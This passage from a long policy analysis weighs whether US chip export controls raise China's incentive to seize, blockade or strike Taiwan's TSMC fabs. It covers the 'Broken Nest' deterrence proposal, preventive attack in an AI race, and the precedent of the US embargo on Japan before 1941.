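McKinney's other example is a column by Chen Feng, a popular columnist, who called Taiwan's chip industry a potential "springboard for China's economic transformation". The column appeared in December 2022, after the controls, but its title translates roughly as "The dawn of peaceful unification with Taiwan is quietly rising". So Chen Feng was counting the fabs among the benefits of unification, not calling for a war to get them. McKinney concedes that the two examples may not settle the matter, and argues only that influential people in China think about TSMC in terms of costs and benefits.

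McKinney cites no official or military document that treats the fabs as a war aim. He and Harris quote a Chinese military text, the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, but the passages concern surprise attack, local wars and Taiwan's status as a core interest. Chinese officials usually present unification as a political goal. Liu Jieyi, then head of the government's Taiwan Affairs Office, said in an August 2022 speech translated by CSIS that unification and national rejuvenation had entered an "irreversible historical process".

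Other Chinese writers have responded to American pressure by calling for China to build its own fabs. Liu Jianli of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, argued for this in *US moves will only backfire and spur China in high-tech* (2022). A 2023 Chinese commentary, also translated by CSIS, urges the government to concentrate resources on a domestic production chain and "an independent manufacturing base".

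Public silence is weak evidence against a secret plan, since a government that meant to capture the fabs would have no reason to announce it. Still, the fourth step rests on one conditional remark by a government economist and one column about peaceful unification.

### The proposed ban on foreign foundries

Beijing's dealings with its own companies may reveal more about its intentions than economists' speeches do. In July 2026, the Commerce Ministry was asking companies about rules that would stop TSMC and other foreign chipmakers from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, according to Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026).

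In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published that September, Sherry Hsiao concluded from this that Beijing already seemed to assume it would have to build its AI industry without Taiwan's fabs. If Xi Jinping wanted Taiwan mainly for its chip production, cutting Chinese companies off from it would work against his aim.

A practical reason to agree with her is that engineers design a chip for one foundry's process, and moving it to another can take a year or more of extra work. If China planned to capture TSMC's fabs, it would want its designers to keep working with TSMC's processes. But a ban would also suit a government that expected to fight over Taiwan for other reasons, because its companies would have less to lose when the fabs stopped. A ban would therefore have been evidence against a plan to seize the fabs, but not against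 a plan for war.

The ministry's published draft did not include the ban. On 16 October 2026 China proposed to prohibit or restrict exports of 40 technologies (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). The restricted technologies include design technology for AI chips stacked or placed side by side in one package (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). A Chinese company would normally need a licence to send such technology to a foreign foundry. But 谢 and 黄 of the state news agency Xinhua report that the licences would be automatic when a company has its chips made abroad (*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). The ministry expected companies to be able to export almost as soon as they applied.

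The draft was still open for comment, so the final rules could differ. But Beijing had apparently decided that its chip designers should keep using foreign foundries as long as they could. Five weeks later, Washington blocked most of that access.

That removes much of the basis for Sherry Hsiao's argument, but it doesn't show that China wants to capture the fabs. Ordering chips from TSMC is far cheaper than conquering Taiwan, and a government would want the orders to continue whether or not it had ever considered war. The November rule matters more for Beijing's expectations because it reduced q, the chance that China keeps getting the chips in peacetime, just after Beijing had chosen to keep buying.

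### What a captured fab would need

Defense Priorities calls TSMC's fabs a "hollow prize" because China could not keep them running. The problems would start before Chinese troops reached the fabs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage a fab's equipment, even if no missile hit the building. Repairing or replacing the equipment could take months or years.

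A repaired fab would still need supplies, people and instructions from outside.

| What the fab needs | Who provides it now | What China might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Taiwan's grid, mostly on imported fuel | Repair the grid and ship in fuel |
| Engineers | TSMC | Pay, coerce or replace them |
| Light-sensitive coatings and other chemicals | Mostly Japanese companies | Use up stocks, then try Chinese products |
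| Parts and service for EUV machines | ASML | Strip some machines to repair others |
| Parts for other machines | Mostly American and Japanese companies | Copy parts or install Chinese machines |
| Design software | Mostly American companies | Use existing copies and Chinese programs |
| Chip designs | Nvidia, Apple and other customers | Use Chinese designs |

A fab's most urgent needs are power and chemicals, because it uses them every day. China could stockpile some of the chemicals before a war, but light-sensitive coatings typically go bad within months, so a stockpile could not replace a supplier for long.

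The machines would fail more gradually. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. The tin slowly dirties the mirror that collects the light, and technicians must regularly clean or replace parts, many of which come only from ASML. Defense Priorities also points to the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and cites an industry study that found at least 50 bottlenecks in the supply chain. The great majority are in the United States or allied countries.

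Getting chip designs would be a smaller problem for China. Nvidia and Apple would stop sending theirs, but Huawei had its phone processors made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process until 2020, and other Chinese designers used the 7-nanometre process until November 2026. Chinese designers could not replace Nvidia's best products, but they could give the seized factories other chips to make.

China would probably find it hardest to replace the engineers. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson 2023) points out that it is much easier to stop people from doing something than to make them do it well. TSMC's staff might refuse to work or quietly sabotage equipment. Even working less carefully could do enormous damage, because yields depend on getting hundreds of steps right. Many Taiwanese executives are American citizens or have children who are, which gives them another reason not to work for Beijing.

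Defense Priorities adds that foreign competitors would soon overtake a captured fab that couldn't get new equipment. That is true, but Chinese leaders would also compare the fab with those of SMIC, which is still years behind TSMC. If it still worked, a TSMC fab could outperform anything in China even after years without further progress.

### Whether Chinese engineers could get it running

McKinney thinks that calling TSMC a hollow prize almost invites China to take it. He argues that Chinese engineers might struggle at first but would probably find a "good enough" solution in time. They have already surprised many outsiders, he notes, with what they achieved on older DUV machines. A threat that depends on foreign suppliers might therefore deter a government that wanted chips next year but not one that could wait ten years.

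The DUV example supports McKinney less than it seems to. SMIC bought working machines from ASML and could still get parts and service for many of them. Its engineers found a clever way to use the machines, which is different from repairing damaged ones without the manufacturer's help. The prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen is better evidence for him, since it suggests that China has people who understand how such a machine works.

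China also would not need EUV machines for every chip. TSMC first made 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines alone, and many AI chips still use that process. SMIC already runs a similar process, so Chinese engineers would know much of what they needed. They would gain most from TSMC's better yields, but these depend heavily on its staff and process knowledge.

The argument depends heavily on missing inputs, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a captured fab needs ten foreign inputs, and China has an 80 percent chance of replacing each one within a few years. If those chances are independent, China has about an 11 percent chance of replacing all ten (0.8<sup>10</sup>). If the chance for each is 95 percent, the chance of replacing all ten rises to about 60 percent.

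China would also have to win the war. If its chance of winning is 50 percent, its chance of ending the war with a working fab (s in the earlier inequality) is about 5 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second. If, as before, China has a 10 percent chance of getting the chips in peace, dependence restrains it in the first case and gives it a motive for war in the second. Dependence becomes a motive for war when China's chance of replacing each input reaches about 85 percent. These chances are probably not independent, because an engineering workforce that can replace one input is more likely to be able to replace the next. The calculation therefore probably understates China's chance of replacing them all.

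China's progress in chipmaking both strengthens and weakens its motive to seize Taiwan's fabs. Each foreign chemical or spare part that China learns to make improves its odds of running a captured fab, but also helps SMIC and so reduces the need for one. China might be most tempted to seize the fabs when it could maintain TSMC's equipment but not build its own. It cannot yet maintain EUV machines, and repairing captured fabs would take years, during which SMIC would also improve.

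### The reported shut-off

The owners and suppliers of the fabs could also disable them deliberately. According to McKinney, Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely and that the Dutch government had practised for such a case. Taiwan's technology minister implied that the command could travel over the internet.

McKinney prefers this method to explosives. A command could stop all the machines at nearly the same time and would be less likely to be set off by accident. The threat would also be more believable coming from the Netherlands and ASML, which would not be under attack and would lose less than Taiwan by carrying it out.

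The command might not arrive, however. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and China could cut them before an invasion. Chinese ships have already cut both cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, supposedly by accident. Taiwan has been buying backup capacity from the satellite operator OneWeb, but McKinney considers it too limited and easier to jam than Starlink, whose satellites pass messages to one another. ASML could in principle make its machines stop when they lose contact, but an ordinary cable fault might then halt much of the world's chip production.

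A software lock also leaves the lasers and mirrors intact. Outsiders do not know how hard the lock would be to undo, so Chinese leaders cannot be sure that they would fail to undo it. The report was about EUV machines, but TSMC makes a large share of its chips without them.

### "Broken Nest"

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published before the Bloomberg report, made the more drastic proposal that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

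McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States could still convince China that an invasion would fail. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy had told them that China's armed forces aimed to take the island in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris therefore wanted to convince Beijing that even a successful invasion would leave it worse off, a strategy known as deterrence by punishment. China's technology companies would lose their main chip supplier during the war, and the economic damage would last for years afterward.

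The threat to disable Taiwan's fabs would work only if China believed it. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would disable them once an invasion was confirmed. Taiwan's leaders could also declare in advance that they would never let an adversary take the industry. Under their plan, the United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate TSMC's engineers and offer them refuge. Taiwan could strengthen the threat by aiming missiles at Chinese fabs, such as SMIC's in Shanghai. McKinney and Harris compare this strategy to Sweden's threat in the Second World War to wreck the iron ore mines that Germany wanted.

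Threatening to destroy the fabs was one part of McKinney and Harris's plan, which also included economic sanctions and preparations for guerrilla resistance. They did not think any one punishment would be enough. They also wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that China would find peace easier to accept. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not take Taiwan even as a gift, because it was "not wantable", and McKinney and Harris hoped to make China see the island that way again.

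Some critics say that chips cannot matter much, because China wanted Taiwan before the industry existed. McKinney replies that China has wanted the island for 75 years but has not invaded because it expected to lose more than it would gain, and that chips now affect both the losses and the gains. He and Harris admit that a Chinese government might one day invade whatever the consequences, but they think basing American policy on that assumption would be a mistake. China's leaders have other goals, including economic growth and stability at home, that a ruined Taiwan would put at risk.

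Others think destroying the fabs would do too much damage. Flournoy put the losses at $2 trillion, and Collins and Erickson warned in 2024 that it would "lock in the worst-case outcome". McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and that the threat deters because it locks in the outcome. But this is a better argument for making the threat than for carrying it out. Once Chinese troops had landed, destroying the fabs would take away the livelihood of many Taiwanese who would survive the war, so Beijing might expect Taipei to hesitate. An automatic trigger would remove the hesitation but could go off by mistake in a crisis.

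Taiwan's own reaction makes the threat to destroy the fabs less believable. Its defence minister said in 2023 that Taiwan would not let the United States "blow up TSMC". McKinney attributes this reaction partly to a Chinese disinformation campaign, which left out that the fabs would be destroyed only if China invaded, and that Taiwan would make the decision. China's Taiwan Affairs Office had published a full-page rebuttal of the article. Beijing's anger could mean that it wants the fabs intact, but the story was also useful for turning Taiwanese opinion against Washington, however much China valued the fabs.

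Taiwan's security chief and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argued instead that threatening to destroy the fabs was unnecessary, since China could not run them without foreign help. If China's chance of running them is as low as 11 percent, destroying them would remove only a small part of what it could expect to gain. The threat is most useful if McKinney is right about Chinese engineers, or if Chinese leaders overestimate those engineers. It would not deter a government that wanted the fabs destroyed to hurt the United States.

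Export controls weaken the economic punishment in this plan but not the threat to destroy the chip factories. McKinney thinks that threat becomes more necessary the longer the controls last.

### A takeover without an invasion

If China wants working fabs, it has reason to avoid the kind of attack that would win Taiwan fastest. Donald Trump told Bloomberg in 2024 that China would hesitate to bombard the island because "they don't want to lose all those chip plants". Collins and Erickson therefore considered whether China could take over TSMC without an invasion. They think this is unlikely but dangerous enough to plan for.

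In one scenario, China starts live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. It orders aircraft bound for the island to land in China first and ships to stop for inspection. Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, and that fuel for the power plants serving the fabs is safe too. Most other shipping companies stay away because their insurers warn them off. Food and fuel run low, unemployment rises, and the White House does not send the US Navy through.

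By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. The heads of SMIC and China's Big Fund then offer to buy 51 percent of the company. The stake would cost about $153 billion, down from $357 billion before the fall. If TSMC and Taiwan's government agree, Beijing will protect traffic to the island. If they refuse, the exercises may go on for months.

The fabs would come through this undamaged, with their power and most of their staff. They would still need ASML and the Japanese chemical companies, but Collins and Erickson think these firms might keep supplying them. The firms now obey American restrictions because they would rather lose Chinese customers than anger Washington, but they might decide differently if Washington had just failed to keep Taiwan's sea lanes open. Western governments would also need the chips, and Beijing could offer to keep selling them.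 Collins and Erickson compare this to the West's reluctance to cut off Russian oil after 2022, and they judge TSMC several times more important to the world economy than Russia's oil industry.

If the suppliers did stay, China would escape most of the controls at once. It would own the fabs that American rules now forbid its companies to use, and it could direct new investment to the mainland.

Whether the suppliers stayed would depend on political decisions. The United States could lead an embargo on software and materials for TSMC, and ASML could refuse to service its machines or perhaps disable them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs "not operable" because they depend on partners abroad. His warning would apply to a forced sale only if those partners were willing to go without TSMC's chips. Even if the suppliers stayed, engineers who disliked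 their new owners could do poor work.

Collins and Erickson suggest ways to block the sale. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share" that would let it veto any buyer, like the one Britain's government holds in Rolls-Royce. Taiwan has stopped such deals before, including bids by a Chinese state-backed firm in 2015 for stakes in three chip-packaging and testing companies. TSMC could also give employees shares that would become void under Chinese control, and American courts could freeze sales made under military pressure. American owners hold 41 percent of TSMC's shares traded in Taiwan. These measures would make a quick purchase harder, but a veto helps only if the government can hold out while the island runs short of fuel. So Collins and Erickson also recommend mines, anti-ship missiles and other weapons that could threaten a blockading fleet.

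The automatic trigger in "Broken Nest" would probably not work in a blockade, because only an invasion would set it off. China would also spend less on fighting than in an invasion and have a better chance of getting working fabs. So if export controls do make TSMC's fabs more tempting, they should increase the appeal of a blockade more than that of an invasion. A blockade could still lead to a great-power war if Beijing wrongly expected the United States not to break it.

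## Would China attack to stop a rival pulling ahead?

China could benefit from shutting down Taiwan's fabs even if nobody ever got them running again. American AI companies get nearly all of their best processors from the island, while export controls have cut Chinese companies off from most of these chips. A blockade or missile strike that stopped TSMC would therefore set American AI back further than Chinese AI. The main objections to seizing the fabs, that China would need ASML's parts and Taiwanese engineers to run them, do not apply to this version of the denial argument.

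### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, make the argument most fully. Powers-Riggs works at CSIS and Bresnick at Georgetown University. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. Leaders in both countries come to believe that superior AI will bring decisive economic and military advantages. Many American policymakers already expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, within a few years.
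2. China has plenty of data and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, but the controls leave it short of advanced chips.
3. The American lead is narrow and rests largely on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.
4. If Beijing decides that the United States is close to a breakthrough China cannot match, it looks for ways to slow American AI, as Washington has tried to slow China's.
5. A move against Taiwan would cut off the chips and advance unification at the same time.
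6. The cut-off would hurt less once TSMC's plants abroad could meet more American demand, so China has a reason to act before then.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan. They also list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a weak economy and corruption scandals that cast doubt on the readiness of China's armed forces.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly argues that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI, and that it could turn the West's advantage in chips into a disadvantage. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

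The controls strengthen this argument in two ways. Before October 2022, a halt at TSMC would have hurt AI companies in both countries. Now it would mostly hurt American ones, especially since the November 2026 rule closed much of the access that Chinese chip designers still had. The controls may also make Beijing fear falling behind, which would give it a reason to slow the United States.

### What China's leaders would have to believe

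Let F be what China would lose if the United States pulled far ahead in AI, and e the share of that loss that an attack would prevent. China then loses F in peace and (1 − e)F in war, so the fear of falling behind favours war by eF. If nothing else about the future changes, China prefers war when

pB − C − L + eF > 0

In the earlier starting case, war was 30 worse than peace. If F is 40, an attack that prevented half of the loss would narrow that gap to 10, and one that prevented a tenth would narrow it to 26. The earlier table made peace worse by 10 on the assumption that war would remove the whole loss.

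F is not multiplied by p, the chance of winning, because China could stop Taiwan's fabs even in a war it lost, though it would have to win to run them. A wish to hurt American AI could therefore influence China's leaders even if they doubted they could take the island.

Chinese leaders would have a strong motive to attack only if they believed that AI will decide the balance of power, that China is falling behind for good (F is small), that an attack would close much of the gap (e is small), and that they would survive the war.

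### Far behind in chips, close behind in models

China has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. That was less than each of the largest American cloud companies owned, and the share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

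Other estimates of China's share are higher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data but counts the electric power that the chips draw, which puts China at about 11 percent. Chinese-made chips generally do less computing per watt, so this method overstates China's share of computing power. The forecast assumes a rise to about 15 percent by 2031. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) already gives China 15 percent of "frontier" computing power and the United States 75 percent, a fivefold American advantage. In Epoch AI's data, the five cloud companies alone own about fourteen times as much computing power as all Chinese companies.

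China cannot soon make up the difference at home. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and finds that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The paper forecasts that Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but not catch up, because the controls limit what Huawei most needs in order to grow.

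Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. In a late November 2026 newsletter post, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) describes the American lead as stretching from 3–6 months to 9 months. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations reports a general view that the lead is a matter of months, though its true size is hard to assess, partly because American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

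A country can have models nearly as good as a rival's and still be far behind in computing power, which is needed to run models as well as train them. If two countries have equally good AI agents but one has fourteen times the computing power, that country can run roughly fourteen times as many agents on weapons design, hacking or further AI research. Chinese leaders have little reason to panic if they care most about the quality of the best model, but more if they care about how much work AI can do. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that the shortage of computing power has already slowed some Chinese companies. DeepSeek, for example, delayed a model because of it.

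Neither measure shows that China is behind for good. A lag of a few months would matter as much as a permanent one only if AI soon sped up its own development so sharply that a small lead kept growing. Some people at American AI companies expect this, but it is not clear that anyone in Beijing who would decide on war does.

### What Chinese leaders say about advanced AI

Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and that China had to face up to its weaknesses in it. He called for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications. That August, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set targets for adoption of AI devices and agents across the economy of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The speech and the plan both emphasized using AI widely more than being first to AGI.

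This could mean that Beijing thinks American talk of AGI is exaggerated, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, offers another explanation in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. China might be content to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. It would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than attack them and halt the work it hoped to copy.

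Beijing's rationing of Nvidia's chips fits either explanation. A government that expected the race to be decided within two or three years would probably have bought every H200 it could get, but Chinese officials were evidently willing to give up some computing power now for independence later.

Xi warned of conflict when he met President Trump in Beijing in May 2026, and Chinese state media reported that the warning was about mishandling "the Taiwan question". Around the same time, the two governments agreed that AI safety measures were important and planned their first official talks on AI as a follow-up. No Chinese leader is known to have publicly presented America's lead in AI as a reason to attack Taiwan.

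But leaders' beliefs can change faster than the technology. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that progress in American laboratories, continued controls and alarming language from Washington and Silicon Valley could make Chinese leaders reconsider. American officials have often used such language. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that neither country could risk letting the other gain a decisive advantage.

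### How much an attack would slow American AI

The immediate damage from a halt in Taiwanese chip production would be large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres. If all new chips came from Taiwan and growth continued at that pace, a one-year halt would leave American companies with about 30 percent of the computing power they would otherwise have had by the end of the year.

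After an attack, American companies would still have the chips they had already installed. Suppose American companies own 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies own 10. The attack stops all new American supply, while Chinese fabs add 10 units in the first year and double their output every year after that.

| Years after the attack | American computing power | Chinese computing power |
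|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 160 |

Without the attack, the American total would have reached 330 after one year. The attack would immediately stop the gap from widening, but China would not catch up until the fourth year.

Even this example overstates China's position. Sanctions would cut off the foreign machines and spare parts that China's fabs depend on. American companies would still get some chips from Arizona, and perhaps from Intel and Samsung. The US government could also shift computing power from chatbots and advertising to the armed forces, so military AI might suffer much less than the industry as a whole.

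The United States could retaliate against Chinese AI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it or force concessions. Most of China's fabs and data centres are on its mainland, where an American strike would risk nuclear escalation. Even so, China could not count on expanding its fabs undisturbed while Taiwan's stood idle.

China also has less risky ways to slow American AI. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes, with possible targets including laboratories, data centres and power lines as well as chip foundries. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to rely on such methods. They describe a balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Beijing can also restrict exports of rare earth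 metals, as it did in 2025. A leader who mainly wanted to delay an American laboratory would probably try several of these methods before starting the most dangerous kind of war.

An attack on Taiwan makes more sense for a leader who already wants the island. For such a leader, the damage to American AI is an extra benefit, which is how Powers-Riggs and Bresnick present it.

### How soon Arizona could replace Taiwan

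TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in early 2025, including some for Nvidia's AI processors. But many of the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging before American customers could use them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in January 2029. Sherry Hsiao thinks the Arizona plants may come too late to affect the AI race, because the technology is moving fast and shortages of labour and water are delaying construction. American companies also depend on Taiwan for more than its fabs. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers there, some of which would be as hard to replace quickly as TSMC.

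Packaging should move sooner than the rest. Amkor, a large American packaging company, started building a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to begin production in early 2028. Some AI chips could then be finished without being sent to Taiwan, although their high-bandwidth memory would still come mostly from South Korea, and a war might disrupt that supply too.

TSMC said in 2025 that about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips would be in Arizona once it finished its plants there. It has since expanded its plans, so the share could be higher. But if Arizona supplied 30 percent of the advanced chips American companies wanted, a halt to production in Taiwan would still leave them without the other 70 percent.

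The window that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe is therefore real, but it closes slowly and only partly. That weakens the idea of a last chance to act, because China could still do serious damage to American AI in the early 2030s. Its own fabs should also be better by then, which would help it gain ground while American supplies were interrupted. A Chinese planner who looked only at chips could reasonably decide to wait.

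Even before American fabs can replace Taiwan, each one also reduces e, because an attack would prevent less of the American advance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach, in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and prepares for an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons instead of staking its safety on winning the race. These measures would give a rival less reason to attack by limiting the harm it could do.

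### Nuclear weapons and the fear of defeat

China's leaders might attack even with poor prospects if they thought an American lead in AI would destroy them. James Fearon, whose model of preventive war came up earlier, argues in Kreps and colleagues that such a lead would not, because AGI is very unlikely to let a country disarm a nuclear rival that has prepared its forces to survive a first strike. A disarming strike would need an enormous number of things to go right at once, and nobody could test it beforehand. The defender could hide weapons, randomise its plans, keep its command systems off the internet or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

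Fearon argues that fear of a rival's AGI does not justify a preventive attack. North Korea is far poorer and weaker in conventional arms than the United States and South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it far too dangerous to invade. China's nuclear weapons should likewise make it too dangerous to invade, even if a rival leads in AI.

The argument is stronger for China's survival than for its position on Taiwan. An American lead in AI could help the US Navy find submarines or shoot down missiles, and so break a blockade of Taiwan, without threatening the government in Beijing. Chinese leaders might then fear losing any chance of taking the island. Fearon grants that a crisis between nuclear powers becomes more dangerous the more both sides care about the issue, and gives Taiwan as an example.

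Nuclear weapons also make the attack itself risky, because a blockade or strike intended to delay American AI could start the war with the United States that most threatens the Chinese government. In the Bloomberg Economics scenario described earlier, war also costs China a larger share of its GDP than it costs the United States, so China would be accepting the greater overall loss to do more damage to the United States in one industry.

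### How likely researchers think a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, have studied this question most directly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they built a framework of the conditions that make a preventive attack more or less likely and applied it to three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of an attack is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

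The second finding means that some of the danger comes from Washington rather than Beijing. If an American company reached AGI first, the United States would have a monopoly to protect and might attack China to keep it. One likely reason for the difference is that a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to risk war over a technology that doesn't exist yet, while a country that already has AGI knows what it would lose.

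In the RAND study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth, decisive military power and lasting gains for whoever gets it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma in this. In his newsletter, Import AI, he points out that convincing politicians that AI will be powerful may also convince them that a rival's AI is worth attacking.

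*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a wider review by four RAND researchers, counts preventive war among six routes to conflict. According to RAND's summary, the researchers judge all six unlikely to start a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises and nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression. Mueller is a little less reassuring in RAND's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He says uncertainty about AGI could make leaders fear the worst and strike early, or make them unwilling to run a great risk over a danger they cannot measure.

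Sarah Kreps argues that the danger would be greatest during a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack as a way to keep order and proposes mutual restraint and assurances instead.

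None of this work estimates the risk numerically, and no past case closely resembles a race for AGI. The RAND conclusions rest on theory and on how states behaved when rivals were gaining strength or building nuclear weapons. They also mostly concern whether AI could cause a war, but China already has other reasons to consider one over Taiwan. In the example with all the earlier changes included, war was worth only 12 less than peace. If a fear of falling behind added 13 to the value of war, that would make war the better choice in the example, though it would be far too little to start a war between countries with no other quarrel.

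### When the gap is most dangerous

If Chinese models are only months behind, China has little reason to take such a risk. Its companies can hope to catch up by ordinary means, and a war would interrupt their work too. This is a good reply to the denial argument as of late 2026, and it suggests that four years of controls on AI chips have not made China as desperate as the argument assumes.

The gap may be small partly because China got around the controls. Parekh attributes China's progress to smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in nearby countries and training on the outputs of American models. Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three in November 2026. Models trained under the new limits will take months to appear, so it is too early to tell how far this will widen the American lead. But if the tighter controls work, F should rise, and so should the motive for a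 preventive attack.

A wider gap can also make an attack less useful. In the earlier example, China began with a tenth of America's computing power and overtook it in the fourth year after an attack. If China began with only 2 units and added 2 in the first year, still doubling its output every year, it would not overtake the United States until the sixth year. Few governments could expect to keep Taiwan's fabs shut and their own running for that long. The incentive to attack is therefore probably strongest when China is far enough behind to be afraid but could still catch up if American progress stopped. Tighter controls could push China into that position. Much tighter controls could leave it so far behind that an attack would be less useful, but China would have to pass through the more dangerous stage first.

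## Earlier embargoes and technology bans

Critics of the chip controls often cite Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor a little over four months after the United States cut off its oil supply. The main counterexample is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 without going to war with it.

### Japan's search for self-sufficiency

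Japan's army had copied Germany's, so Germany's defeat in 1918 alarmed its officers. They studied the war and concluded that Germany had the best soldiers but lost because the British navy blocked imports it needed. Michael Barnhart, who wrote *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), described this reasoning in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*. Japan was even more vulnerable to a blockade than Germany had been. In 1920 its main exports were silk and salmon. It imported about 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States, the country its navy considered its main enemy.

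The Japanese army wanted to industrialise the country and expand the empire to include the raw materials Japan lacked. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and officers used it to test an economy under military control. In 1936, before the United States had restricted its trade with Japan, the army's programme became government policy. *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton's chapter in a US Army history, says the programme included conquest in China, expansion into Southeast Asia for raw materials, and new war industries.

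The wider invasion of China in 1937 worked against Japan's plan to become self-sufficient. Barnhart calls it "exactly the wrong thing for Japan to do", because it used up the materials Japan had and antagonised the West. One army faction had opposed it for that reason, but a rival faction wanted to deal with China before fighting the Soviet Union. The attempt to become self-sufficient made Japan more dependent on American oil. Japan's oil consumption rose from about 21 million barrels a year in 1931 to over 32 million in 1941, according to CIMSEC, a naval policy group.

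### From scrap iron to oil

The United States tightened its restrictions over two years. The dates below come from *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a US Army War College monograph.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| July 1939 | Gives notice that it will end its commercial treaty with Japan, from January 1940 |
| July 1940 | Bans sales of high-octane aviation fuel, some lubricants and some grades of steel and scrap iron |
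| September 1940 | Bans all scrap iron |
| December 1940 | Adds iron ore, steel and steel products |
| January 1941 | Adds copper, brass, bronze, zinc, nickel and potash |
| July 1941 | Freezes Japanese assets |

U.S. officials had aims besides restraining Japan. Barnhart says that they designed the first controls to keep strategic goods from Germany and save them for Britain and France, but that Japan suffered more because it had fewer resources of its own. The United States also needed the metals to rearm.

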